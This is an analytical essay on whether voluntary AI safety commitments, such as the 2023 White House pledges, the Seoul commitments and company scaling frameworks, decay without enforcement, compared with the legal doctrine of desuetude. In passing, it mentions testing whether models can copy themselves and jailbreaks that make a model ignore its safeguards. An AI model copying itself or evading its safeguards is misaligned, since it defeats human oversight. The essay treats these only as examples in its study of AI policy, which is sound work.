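# Do voluntary AI safety commitments decay when nobody enforces them?

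## What it means for an unenforced promise to decay

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or contract obliges the promiser to keep. Companies in many industries make them, often while legislators are still debating what to require. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and, in some cases, to stop work on a model they cannot make safe. At the time, no authority could fine a company for breaking these promises.

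A promise decays when, over time, the promiser does less of what it promised or the promise itself demands less. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of current AI governance, gives a reason to expect AI promises to decay. A company that spends on safety can expect rivals to undercut it, so competition weakens any commitment that is expensive to keep. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, instead hoped for a "race to the top", in which the wish to build the next model pushes developers to solve the safety problems standing in its way. Both arguments are plausible in theory, and choosing between them requires care about what to count.

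### The terms and the pledges

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. That set changes every few months, and pledges have defined it differently. The White House text of July 2023, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. When more companies joined that September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A company that always trails the leader by six months has no obligations for its new models under the July wording but many under the September wording.

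A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Most frameworks use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. The "if" is usually a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate-level science background make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that reached it needed tighter limits on use and better protection for its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy.

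A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot keep its risks acceptably low. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, included readiness to pause among the components of a good framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, eight of which set conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The wording of those eight varies a lot. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment until its methods caught up with the risk, whereas NVIDIA referred to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which leaves NVIDIA to decide when a pause is necessary.

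Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. METR suggested an early form in 2023. The company would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

The main AI pledges are these:

- White House, 21 July 2023. Seven companies, and later nine more, made eight promises to the Biden administration on testing, security and public reporting.
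- Company frameworks, from 19 September 2023. On that day Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect, the first of its kind.
- Seoul, 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).
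- White House, 29 September 2026. Six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the Trump administration, covering internal controls and outside audits.

### Penalties, watchers and reputations

A promise can be backed by legal penalties, outside monitoring or the threat of lost reputation, and it can have any one of these without the others. Critics who say that voluntary AI safety commitments have "no teeth" don't distinguish between the three.

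Enforcement is a penalty that someone other than the promiser imposes for breaking a promise or rule, such as a court's fine or expulsion from an industry association. The AI pledges began without enforcement. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, wondered at the start how much force the 2023 promises would have without legislation. Three years later Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that a new accord also had no announced enforcement mechanism.

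Companies still face ordinary law. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a computer-fraud statute, and their claim does not depend on whether OpenAI had promised anything about security, so the suit does not enforce a pledge. But it may well push the company in the same direction as a pledge would, which makes it harder to tell why a promise held.

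Monitoring means checking from outside whether someone keeps a promise, with or without the power to punish them. Academics, journalists and auditors can all do it. Wang and colleagues monitored the 2023 promises after finding that nobody had set up an official way to check them. How much a monitor sees often depends on the company being monitored. The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments, but the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) makes an exception for sensitive commercial information.

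Unlike a penalty, loss of reputation doesn't require anyone to decide on it. Customers leave, engineers take jobs elsewhere, and a minister stops returning calls. These reactions depend on a norm, a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, and norms can disappear. If every company in an industry drops the same promise in the same year, outsiders may stop expecting companies to keep it, and dropping it would then no longer damage a company's reputation.

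President Trump seems to have had reputation in mind when he announced the 2026 accord. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him calling it "morally binding" and predicting that the companies would be "policing each other". It is unclear whether they would. A company gains when a rival is caught breaking a commitment, which gives it a reason to look for violations. But a company with a competitor clause also gains when a rival quietly cuts corners, because the clause may then let it do the same.

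### Five events that can look like decay

Suppose a company promised in 2023 to let outside experts test every major model before release, but by 2026 no outside experts are testing any of its models. The example is invented, but for each event that could explain it, something similar has happened with a real pledge.

A company breaches a testing commitment if it releases a model untested while the promise still stands. Critics can point to the date when this happened. A promise decays if breaches become more frequent. A single breach is not enough, since a company might break its promise in the first month and keep it from then on. Vague promises are hard to breach. The 2023 signatories, for example, committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and nobody could name the day on which a company stopped doing that.

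The promise may instead have decayed through quiet neglect. The testers had a month with the first model, a week with the next, and after that only a summary to read. No step was flagrant, and the company announced none of them. This is probably what most people picture when they hear that a promise has decayed, and it is the hardest of the five to see from outside. Eleven of the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored got zero for protecting model weights, which could be neglect but could equally be sensible secrecy about security.

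The company may instead have openly rewritten the promise to demand less, for instance by making outside testing optional. It can then keep its promise fully both before and after the change. Anthropic did something like this when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, a decision the company explained at length. Defenders of such changes can fairly point out that Anthropic said in 2023 that its framework "will evolve over time", that the Seoul signatories reserved the same freedom provided they published their reasons, and that a developer that finds one of its tests useless should drop it. But the revised promise still demands less, even if the company had a good reason to change it.

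Companies do not always announce changes to their commitments. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in safety frameworks, separates weakenings that companies announced from those they did not. OpenAI's change log for version 2 of its framework listed the new competitor clause, but none of the log's twelve items mentioned a footnote under which, if a model had tested below the "High" threshold, adapted versions of it would ordinarily need no further safeguards. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them, and did not explain the change. Changing a single verb can weaken a commitment. Google DeepMind once wrote that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, "will" lead to updates of its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough. It later wrote that safety cases "may be updated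 if deemed necessary".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that without logs and reasons, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening. OpenAI and xAI both promised at Seoul to explain changes of approach publicly. If either company weakens its framework without explanation, it therefore arguably breaks its Seoul promise, even if it doesn't breach the framework itself.

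A promise can also expire under its own terms, as when a company promises two years of outside testing and the two years end. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A company that published on time fulfilled that part of the pledge, and not publishing again in 2026 should not count against it.

Lastly, a legislature may have replaced the promise with a law. If outside testing becomes compulsory, a company can remove its voluntary promise to do it from its website with no loss to anybody. The 2023 signatories meant their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so replacing them with law would also make them expire. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises still stand unless a state statute is enough.

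A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so following one's own framework is no longer purely voluntary there. But the developer still writes much of the content, so a law like this can more easily stop a company from ignoring its framework than from writing a weaker one.

### Two dates and a comparison

To show that a promise has decayed, one needs the same promise, judged by the same standard, at two dates. A single low score will not do. Take three invented companies and score each on the share of its promises that it keeps:

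| Invented company | Follow-through in 2023 | Follow-through in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

An examiner who arrives in 2026 with no earlier records finds three companies each keeping 50% of their promises, and cannot tell which company's promises decayed. Only B's did, falling from 80%. A kept half of its promises throughout, and C more than doubled the share it kept. Closer monitoring after 2023 might have held B at 80%, but A had fallen short from the start.

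In the most thorough scoring of an AI pledge, Wang and colleagues gave the sixteen White House signatories an average of 53%, based on evidence up to 31 December 2024. A score at one date is enough to measure whether companies had kept their promises, which was the study's aim, but it cannot show whether the promises were getting stronger or weaker.

Scoring the companies again would help only if the standard stayed the same. Two members of the team independently scored all 480 pairings of company and criterion from the same evidence, and before discussing their differences they agreed on 363, about three quarters. A later team could move the average by several points by settling such disagreements differently. The scores also depend on what companies disclose. Even if its behavior didn't change, a company's score would fall if it took old documents offline and rise if it hired a better report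 writer.

Decay is hard to measure partly because companies rewrite their promises. If a company meets six of the ten requirements in its framework, it scores 60%. If it then deletes the four it never met, it scores 100% without changing its conduct. Against the original ten it still scores 60%, and the number of requirements has fallen to six. A study of decay has to report both the score against the original requirements and the drop in their number, because the 100% score alone would suggest improvement.

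Suppose all this works out, and follow-through on some promise really did fall from 80% to 50%. The lack of enforcement may still have had little to do with it. Testing may have become more expensive, or the founder who cared about it may have left. What one wants is a similar promise, over the same years, that somebody did enforce. If follow-through on that one slipped only from 80% to 75%, the sum is

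(50 − 80) − (75 − 80) = −30 + 5 = −25,

and 25 of the 30 points plausibly come from the missing penalty. If the enforced promise fell to 55%, the same sum leaves only 5 points, and the main cause lies elsewhere. The arithmetic assumes that the two promises were otherwise alike. They seldom are, because authorities choose what to enforce, and they may well choose the promises that companies find easiest to keep or the ones they most want to escape.

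Steady follow-through doesn't show that a promise worked, because a company may promise only what it was already doing for commercial reasons. It will then keep its word for years without enforcement, even though the promise changed nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report, perhaps after six months, what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the promise changed anything. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023.

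Good comparisons are scarce for AI because the leading companies made much the same promises within a few years of one another, and none of those promises carried a penalty at the time. California's law may eventually provide a contrast. Older fields have longer records, and statutes are especially useful because their wording can stay fixed for a century while officials stop applying them, a situation that the legal doctrine of desuetude addresses.

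## Laws that lapse because nobody enforces them

Desuetude is the doctrine that a law loses its force when officials have long left it unenforced and people openly ignore it. Johnson (2022), in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, traces it to Roman law. The Romans accepted custom as a source of law, so they found it natural that custom could also end a law. The jurist Julian wrote that a statute could lapse by everyone's silent agreement as well as by a legislator's vote.

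For the Romans, a law lapsed through disuse only if people had disregarded it so widely and for so long that one could conclude they had agreed to drop it. Lack of enforcement was not enough, because hardly anybody might have broken the law, or an emperor might have chosen to forgive the few who did. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who founded the German school that took up the Roman idea in the 19th century, made the same distinction. He argued that if no case had arisen to which a law applied, no contrary custom could have formed, and the law stood.

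The doctrine also took hold in Scotland. A writer on Scots law in the 1771 Encyclopaedia Britannica reasoned that custom and statute both rest on the lawgiver's will, so a statute could "go into disuse by a posterior contrary custom". The doctrine still matters for Acts of the old Scottish Parliament, which ended in 1707. In a 1995 written answer (Hansard, *Acts of Parliaments of Scotland*), a minister explained that such an Act is presumed to remain in force unless someone proves a contrary practice to a Scottish court. The Records of the Parliaments of Scotland counted 83 Acts that survived in whole or in part (*Pre-1707 statutes still in force*, 2017).

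English judges once seemed open to desuetude, the idea that a law can lapse through disuse. After Henry VII filled his treasury by prosecuting people under forgotten statutes, the magistrates who had helped him argued that a judge had no right to disregard a statute merely because it had fallen out of use. They were convicted anyway. In 1795 a court declined to apply a statute that nobody had enforced for ninety years. But the 18th-century legal commentator William Blackstone insisted that no custom could prevail against an express Act of Parliament. The 19th-century legal theorist John Austin supported that position with his theory that every law is a command, since a command is still a command when people ignore it. Modern English courts unanimously reject desuetude.

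American courts took longer to decide whether a law can lapse through disuse. In 1840 Iowa's supreme court refused to apply a thirty-year-old ban on settling public land, since enforcing it might have sent many unsuspecting settlers to prison. Within a few decades the states that had tentatively accepted this doctrine, known as desuetude, abandoned it, and Pennsylvania punished Philadelphia fireworks sellers under a 163-year-old statute that a legal digest had listed as obsolete. Courts usually reject desuetude because, under the separation of powers, only legislators may repeal laws. West Virginia is the only American jurisdiction that now accepts it as a defense.

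### A law that lapsed: *Printz*

In 1986 Kable Oil, a West Virginia company, found that its manager, Larry Kesecker, had embezzled from it. Auditors eventually put the loss at $395,515. The owner, Charles Printz Sr., was close to Kesecker and preferred repayment to an embarrassing trial. His son, a lawyer, drafted a confession and an agreement under which Kesecker would sell his house. In August 1987 the son sent a "final demand" letter, giving Kesecker a choice between a strict repayment plan and prosecution. Kesecker accepted the plan, then hired a lawyer, and the talks collapsed. The owner went to the authorities, and Kesecker pleaded guilty.

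The state bar's ethics committee recommended a public reprimand for the son because lawyers were not supposed to threaten criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil matter. The court decided that this rule did not cover otherwise legitimate negotiations. But a 1923 statute made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting an offense, and on its face that was what the son had proposed. So the negotiations were legitimate only if the statute had lapsed.

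Justice Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz*, set three conditions for a criminal statute to lapse, and found that the facts met them all:

- The statute must forbid only acts that are wrong because a law forbids them, not acts that are wrong in themselves. Fifty years without a prosecution for ax murder would not make ax murder lawful. A victim of theft who offers not to prosecute if he gets his money back is doing something most people would find reasonable, and Neely thought that a ban on it "utterly defies both human nature and good sense".
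- People must have violated the statute openly, notoriously and pervasively for a long period. Neely relied on a handbook by two law professors, Hazard and Hodes, who treated this kind of bargaining as an ordinary part of representing a company that has caught an employee stealing.
- Officials must have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it. The last reported prosecution under the statute dated from 1938, and Neely found no reported conviction for a crime of this type anywhere in the United States in the previous 20 years.

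The court dismissed the charges and voided the statute only insofar as it stopped victims from seeking restitution. A victim who demanded his money back plus another $20,000 would still be committing a crime. The legislature could also revive any lapsed statute by passing it again.

The evidence for the last two conditions was thinner than the ruling's confident tone suggests. Neely counted no actual bargains between victims and thieves in West Virginia, and inferred a policy from the absence of reported cases. That absence is equally consistent with prosecutors choosing to ignore such bargains and with prosecutors never hearing of them, since the parties usually have good reason to keep them quiet.

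### A law that survived: *Thompson*

The leading case against the view that laws lapse when nobody enforces them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953). In 1872 and 1873 the assembly that then governed Washington passed laws requiring restaurants to serve any well-behaved person regardless of race. An owner who refused faced a $100 fine and the loss of his license for a year. The city's 1901 legal code left these laws out, although nobody had repealed them, Caplan recalls in *Eat Anywhere* (1989), a memoir of the campaign to revive them. By 1950 most of the city's restaurants turned Black customers away.

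A 1948 report on segregation in the capital drew attention to the "lost laws", and a group of lawyers concluded that they were still valid. The city's chief lawyer took their opinion under study but did not act on it. So in January 1950 Mary Church Terrell, an 86-year-old civil rights campaigner, went with three companions to Thompson's, a cheap cafeteria, where the manager refused to serve them. This time the city prosecuted the restaurant. The trial judge ruled for the restaurant, the next court ruled for the city by two votes to one, and the federal court of appeals ruled for the restaurant by five to four. The Supreme Court then ruled for the city without dissent.

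Justice Douglas, who wrote the opinion, said that officials cannot amend or end a law by failing to enforce it, because "the repeal of laws is as much a legislative function as their enactment." He accepted that enforcing a forgotten law might be hard on innocent people, but he thought this justified leniency in enforcement and did not affect the law's validity. Four days after the ruling, Terrell's party went back to Thompson's, where the manager carried her tray to the table. Her lawyer withdrew the complaints. The D.C. Circuit later held that, for restaurants, the 1873 Act had replaced the 1872 Act.

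The case could have gone the other way under Neely's conditions. Restaurants had broken the law openly for decades and nobody had prosecuted them, so the outcome would have depended on whether a judge thought that refusing to serve someone because of race was wrong in itself or merely forbidden. In the segregated Washington of 1950, a judge could easily have decided it was merely forbidden.

Terrell remembered that in the 1890s a Black person could dine anywhere in Washington. Johnson writes that the laws had gone unenforced for more than seventy-five years by the time of the case, so enforcement had stopped by the 1870s. If both are right, restaurants kept serving Black customers for about two decades with no threat of prosecution, and stopped when national politics turned toward segregation. The evidence for this is one woman's memory, and the restaurants may never have had the statute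 in mind. Still, it is some evidence that people don't always stop obeying a rule as soon as nobody punishes them for breaking it.

### Should old laws lapse?

The best argument for desuetude is fair warning. Neely compared a long-unused law to a vague one, because an ordinary person cannot tell from either that he risks prosecution. It is also unfair to single out one defendant for what everybody does, and prosecutors who do so often have some other aim. Johnson describes an Idaho prosecutor who, in the late 1990s, charged eight pregnant high school girls and their boyfriends with fornication. Most of the girls had been arrested after applying for public assistance. Alabama charged Martin Luther King Jr. under a tax perjury statute that it had never used against anyone.

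Another argument for desuetude is that legislatures seldom repeal laws that go unenforced. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel pointed out that too few people suffer from such laws to press for repeal. Politicians also worry that voters will see a vote to repeal an adultery law as a vote for adultery; the drafters of Alabama's code kept its adultery law partly because they doubted that repeal could pass. Bickel wanted courts to refuse to convict under unenforced laws, forcing legislators to decide whether they still wanted them. On this view, a judge who applies desuetude does not overrule the legislature, since legislators remain free to pass the law again.

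Opponents reply that someone still has to decide that a law has lapsed, which amounts to repealing it. They add that the doctrine would let officials get rid of a law they disliked by neglecting it for long enough. *Thompson* is their best example, because a rule of lapse would have rewarded the neglect that had let segregation spread. Johnson answers the first objection by basing desuetude on the constitutional guarantee of due process, so that a judge who strikes down a long-unenforced criminal law is doing what judges already do with other unconstitutional laws. He would also ask whether the state had meaningfully enforced the law for an honest reason, so that an occasional prosecution for some other purpose would not prevent it from lapsing. American courts have not taken up his approach, but the Supreme Court has never squarely rejected it, because *Thompson* dealt only with whether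 disuse repeals a statute.

The worry about losing good laws is harder to answer, because people disagree about which laws are good. In July 2022 a West Virginia trial court blocked an abortion ban more than 150 years old, partly on grounds of desuetude. Anyone who welcomes both that ruling and *Thompson* needs a test other than age and disuse to tell the two laws apart.

*A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) draws on 62 works of legal scholarship to define an obsolete rule as one that has become less likely to do mostly good because circumstances have changed and its assumptions no longer hold. This can happen in four ways, which may overlap: people stop enforcing and obeying the rule, its methods stop serving its aims, its purpose expires, or applying it starts to do harm. The 1873 Act was clearly no longer enforced or obeyed, but its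 purpose had not expired, since there was far more discrimination for it to prevent in 1950 than in Terrell's youth. Salvador accepts that calling a rule obsolete takes a value judgment as well as evidence, so his scheme will not settle the abortion case. It does at least separate rules that have stopped making sense from rules that people merely find inconvenient, and a company that drops a safety promise will nearly always say that the promise stopped making sense.

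### How far the comparison with a company's promise goes

Savigny's caution applies directly to AI safety commitments. If no model has reached a capability threshold in a company's safety framework, years without the promised safeguards are no evidence of decay, just as years without prosecutions are no evidence that a law has lapsed if nobody has broken it. To detect decay, one has to find occasions when the commitment called for action and check what the company did.

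Open breaches that go unanswered probably work in a similar way. The Iowa court thought that long disuse gave settlers good reason to believe the ban was no longer in force. A company's engineers and rivals may draw the same conclusion about a safety promise after watching it fail a few times without consequence. With both laws and safety promises, people are also tempted to keep the words and drop the practice. The lawyer Thurman Arnold observed in 1935 that Americans left morals laws unenforced so that they could carry on as they were, and unrepealed so that they could keep their morals. A company can keep a safety promise on its website for much the same reason.

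A company can rewrite its own promise in a day, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but a statute stays on the books until a legislature repeals it. That is why Terrell could use an Act of 1873 in 1950. If Washington's restaurant owners could have amended the Act, they would presumably have done so around 1901, leaving Terrell nothing to revive. There is also usually no prosecutor who could revive a company's promise, except under laws like California's that require developers to follow their own frameworks.

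Fair warning is the best argument for letting old laws lapse, but it barely applies to old promises. It protects people from rules they had no hand in writing and may never have heard of, whereas a company wrote its own promise, knows what is in it, and can publicly withdraw it at any time. The company can hardly complain of unfair surprise when a critic quotes its words from three years earlier. The Roman argument from consent is just as weak here. When a company ignores its own promise, the people the promise was meant to protect have not agreed to anything, just as Black Washingtonians had not agreed to the neglect of the 1873 Act.

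Unenforced statutes are also imperfect evidence about promises that never carried a penalty, because a state can start enforcing a statute again. In 1961 the Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives. The state had brought only one case under it since 1879, a test case, and drug stores sold contraceptives openly. Connecticut then prosecuted people under the same law, which led the Court to strike it down in *Griswold* in 1965. Someone who obeys an unenforced statute may be allowing for the risk of prosecution. A company that keeps a purely voluntary promise faces no such risk, so one might expect its promise to decay faster.

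While the case was in court, Terrell's campaigners also picketed stores that refused to serve Black customers at their lunch counters. Kresge's gave in after eight weeks and the Hecht Company after about six months, both before any final ruling. Another group's earlier picket of a drug store had failed because the store had few Black customers to lose. This kind of pressure can also work on an AI company, but it needs people who know they have been wronged. Unlike a customer who is refused service, a chatbot user cannot tell whether the company tested the chatbot as promised.

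## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight promises about AI safety. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed on 26 July 2024.

### The eight promises

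In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from independent experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against thieves and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools, so that people can recognize AI-generated audio and images;
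6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

None of the White House commitments is a promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes four leading developers weakening promises to pause that they had made elsewhere.

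Some of the eight commitments are vague, but the testing commitment lists specific dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself, and one can ask a company whether it tested for that.

Under the July wording, promises about particular models applied only beyond "the current industry frontier", which the signers illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. They did not make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day a company releases its next model. Under the first reading, the promises cover nearly every flagship model since, because nearly all of them outperform GPT-4, while under the second they cover only a model that beats all its rivals. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), avoided this ambiguity by comparing each new model with the company's own best.

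Both the companies and the Biden administration saw the commitments as temporary. The companies meant them to last only until regulation replaced them, and in September the White House called them a "bridge to government action". In the July fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration promised to "remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it set up no monitoring.

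### After the executive order

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of high-risk systems to give the government their safety test results before release, as the law firm Taft explains in *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration* (2025). For about fifteen months, the law required part of what the companies had promised. The White House (2024) announced Apple's signature nine months after the order, so the administration evidently did not think the order had ended the corresponding promises under their own terms, though one could argue that it had.

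President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to share details of the most powerful models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The voluntary commitments stayed in place because they had never depended on the order, but the administration that had requested them and taken some interest in whether companies kept them was no longer in office.

*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written by the federal technology news site FedScoop between the election and the inauguration, gives some idea of how firmly the companies held to their commitments. FedScoop asked all sixteen whether they would keep them. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that did not answer the question. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop quoted nothing from the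 other seven. Only three of the sixteen publicly reaffirmed their commitments, though this does not show that the others had abandoned theirs.

A few weeks after the revocation, the promises disappeared from Anthropic's website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the removal was not "a change in substance" and that the company still followed the commitments. By late August 2025 Anthropic had put the White House pledge back on its list, so the removal was probably an editing mistake. However, the page also names the commitments that each safety practice serves, and these include the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct but never the 2023 White House promises.

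### How sixteen companies scored

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani divided the White House's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. The researchers gave a signer a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after 2024.

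The companies' average score was 53.3% and the median was 50.0%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Adobe about 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
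| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The published paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored about 50%.)

The July 2023 signers scored much higher than the September ones, 69.0% against 44.6%. They had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business already fitted the promises better. The scores support this explanation, because the kind of company seems to matter more than the date of signing. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and those six averaged 74.4%. Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored the same as Palantir, a September signer.

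The companies with the oldest commitments scored highest, though they should have scored lowest if age alone weakened commitments. This is weak evidence against decay, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

The promise to protect model weights had the lowest score. Eleven of the sixteen companies got zero, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and no company met all three. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% can be right, because five companies with at most two points each cannot total more than 10 of the 48 possible points, or 20.8%. Some of the zeros are less damning than they look, since several signers hardly develop models and have few weights to protect.

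The watermarking score overstates compliance for a similar reason. It averaged 92.2%, the highest of the eight promises, but half of the signers made no audio or image models, and most of these received full marks for a promise that did not apply to them. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarking, so a company could add 13 percentage points to its overall score this way. Savigny did not count a law as disused until a case had arisen under it, and by that standard the companies without such models should be left out. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was still 83.9%, higher than for any other promise.

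Scores on the remaining indicators varied widely. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger on the White House's list, and only these two had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

### What the scores leave out

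The scores depend on what a company publishes, but only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed the signers to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept the other seven perfectly and still scored zero on them. A company may even have good reason to keep secret how it protects its model weights.

Wang and colleagues accept all this, but reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what they choose to disclose, because they made the promises in public, at a high-profile event, and had spoken in favor of transparency. They add that using only the companies' own documents lets companies control their scores. They also point out that each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without endangering anything.

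These are good reasons for wanting companies to publish more. They don't turn a zero into a broken promise.

The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other practices worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But the team did not accept every claim of compliance. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but got no point because it had not specified that the program covered its AI systems.

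### The journalists' reviews of 2024

Journalists could ask about conduct directly, though they mostly had to rely on what companies and former employees told them. Around the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signers, and all but Inflection answered. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on outside reporting of flaws. According to FedScoop, she also found progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, the areas where Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence. Companies may have been more willing to tell a reporter that they protected their model weights than to publish how they did so.

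*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published the same summer in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, was harsher. It drew on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work. He thought that most companies technically met most commitments, often in a weak form. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, though the White House text lists that danger. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which a model might need before it could copy itself.

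Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. Yet OpenAI was one of only two companies to get every point for testing from Wang and colleagues. Both findings can be true because a yes-or-no indicator gives the same point for a week of testing as for three months. A company could therefore cut its testing a little more with each model and keep a perfect score.

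By November, companies were describing their own compliance more favorably. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, collected updates from the original signers, all of whom reported testing their systems before release. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said that the companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report with each major new system. Wang and colleagues partly support him, since they found reporting among the better-kept promises. The critics Miller quotes mostly warned about the future. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators that her time there had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Miller also noticed that no company's update contained the word "audit".

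### Can any single promise be followed over time?

The record shows weak and uneven compliance from the first year, but not a decline. Reviewers in mid-2024 had already found most of the gaps that Wang and colleagues found at the end of that year, and nobody had measured what the companies were doing before they signed. FedScoop noted that many of the promises covered things the companies were probably working on anyway, so the White House may have had little effect on even the good scores.

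The promise to reward people for reporting flaws seems the easiest to compare across two dates, because both Transformer and Wang and colleagues examined it. Transformer reported that in mid-2024 OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. At the end of the year, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for this promise. OpenAI may have widened its program in between, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a looser standard than Stein-Perlman did.

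Two versions of Anthropic's page on its commitments allow a rough comparison over time for outside testing, watermarking and public reporting. The archived version is dated 19 November 2024, but Anthropic must have edited it later, because it mentions a project the company launched in February 2025. The current version dates from 23 July 2026. Both are Anthropic's own account of itself, so they are better evidence of what it is willing to promise than of what it does.

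Little has changed on outside testing. In both versions, Anthropic names the British and American government AI testing institutes and METR as outside evaluators. The wording has loosened slightly, from "we work with" these organizations to "we have worked with" a variety of them. The new wording does not commit the company to anything for its next model, but one change of tense doesn't show much. The page also omits how long the evaluators had and which models they saw, the details that would reveal any neglect.

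Watermarking has been moving from a voluntary promise toward a legal requirement. In the older version, Anthropic said it continued to explore the technology with industry and academia. By July 2026 it was preparing to comply with "applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". The 2023 promise covered only audio and images, and Claude produced neither when Anthropic signed, so the promise required little of the company. For companies that do make images, a legal duty to label them would be the kind of regulation that the signers expected to replace their promise.

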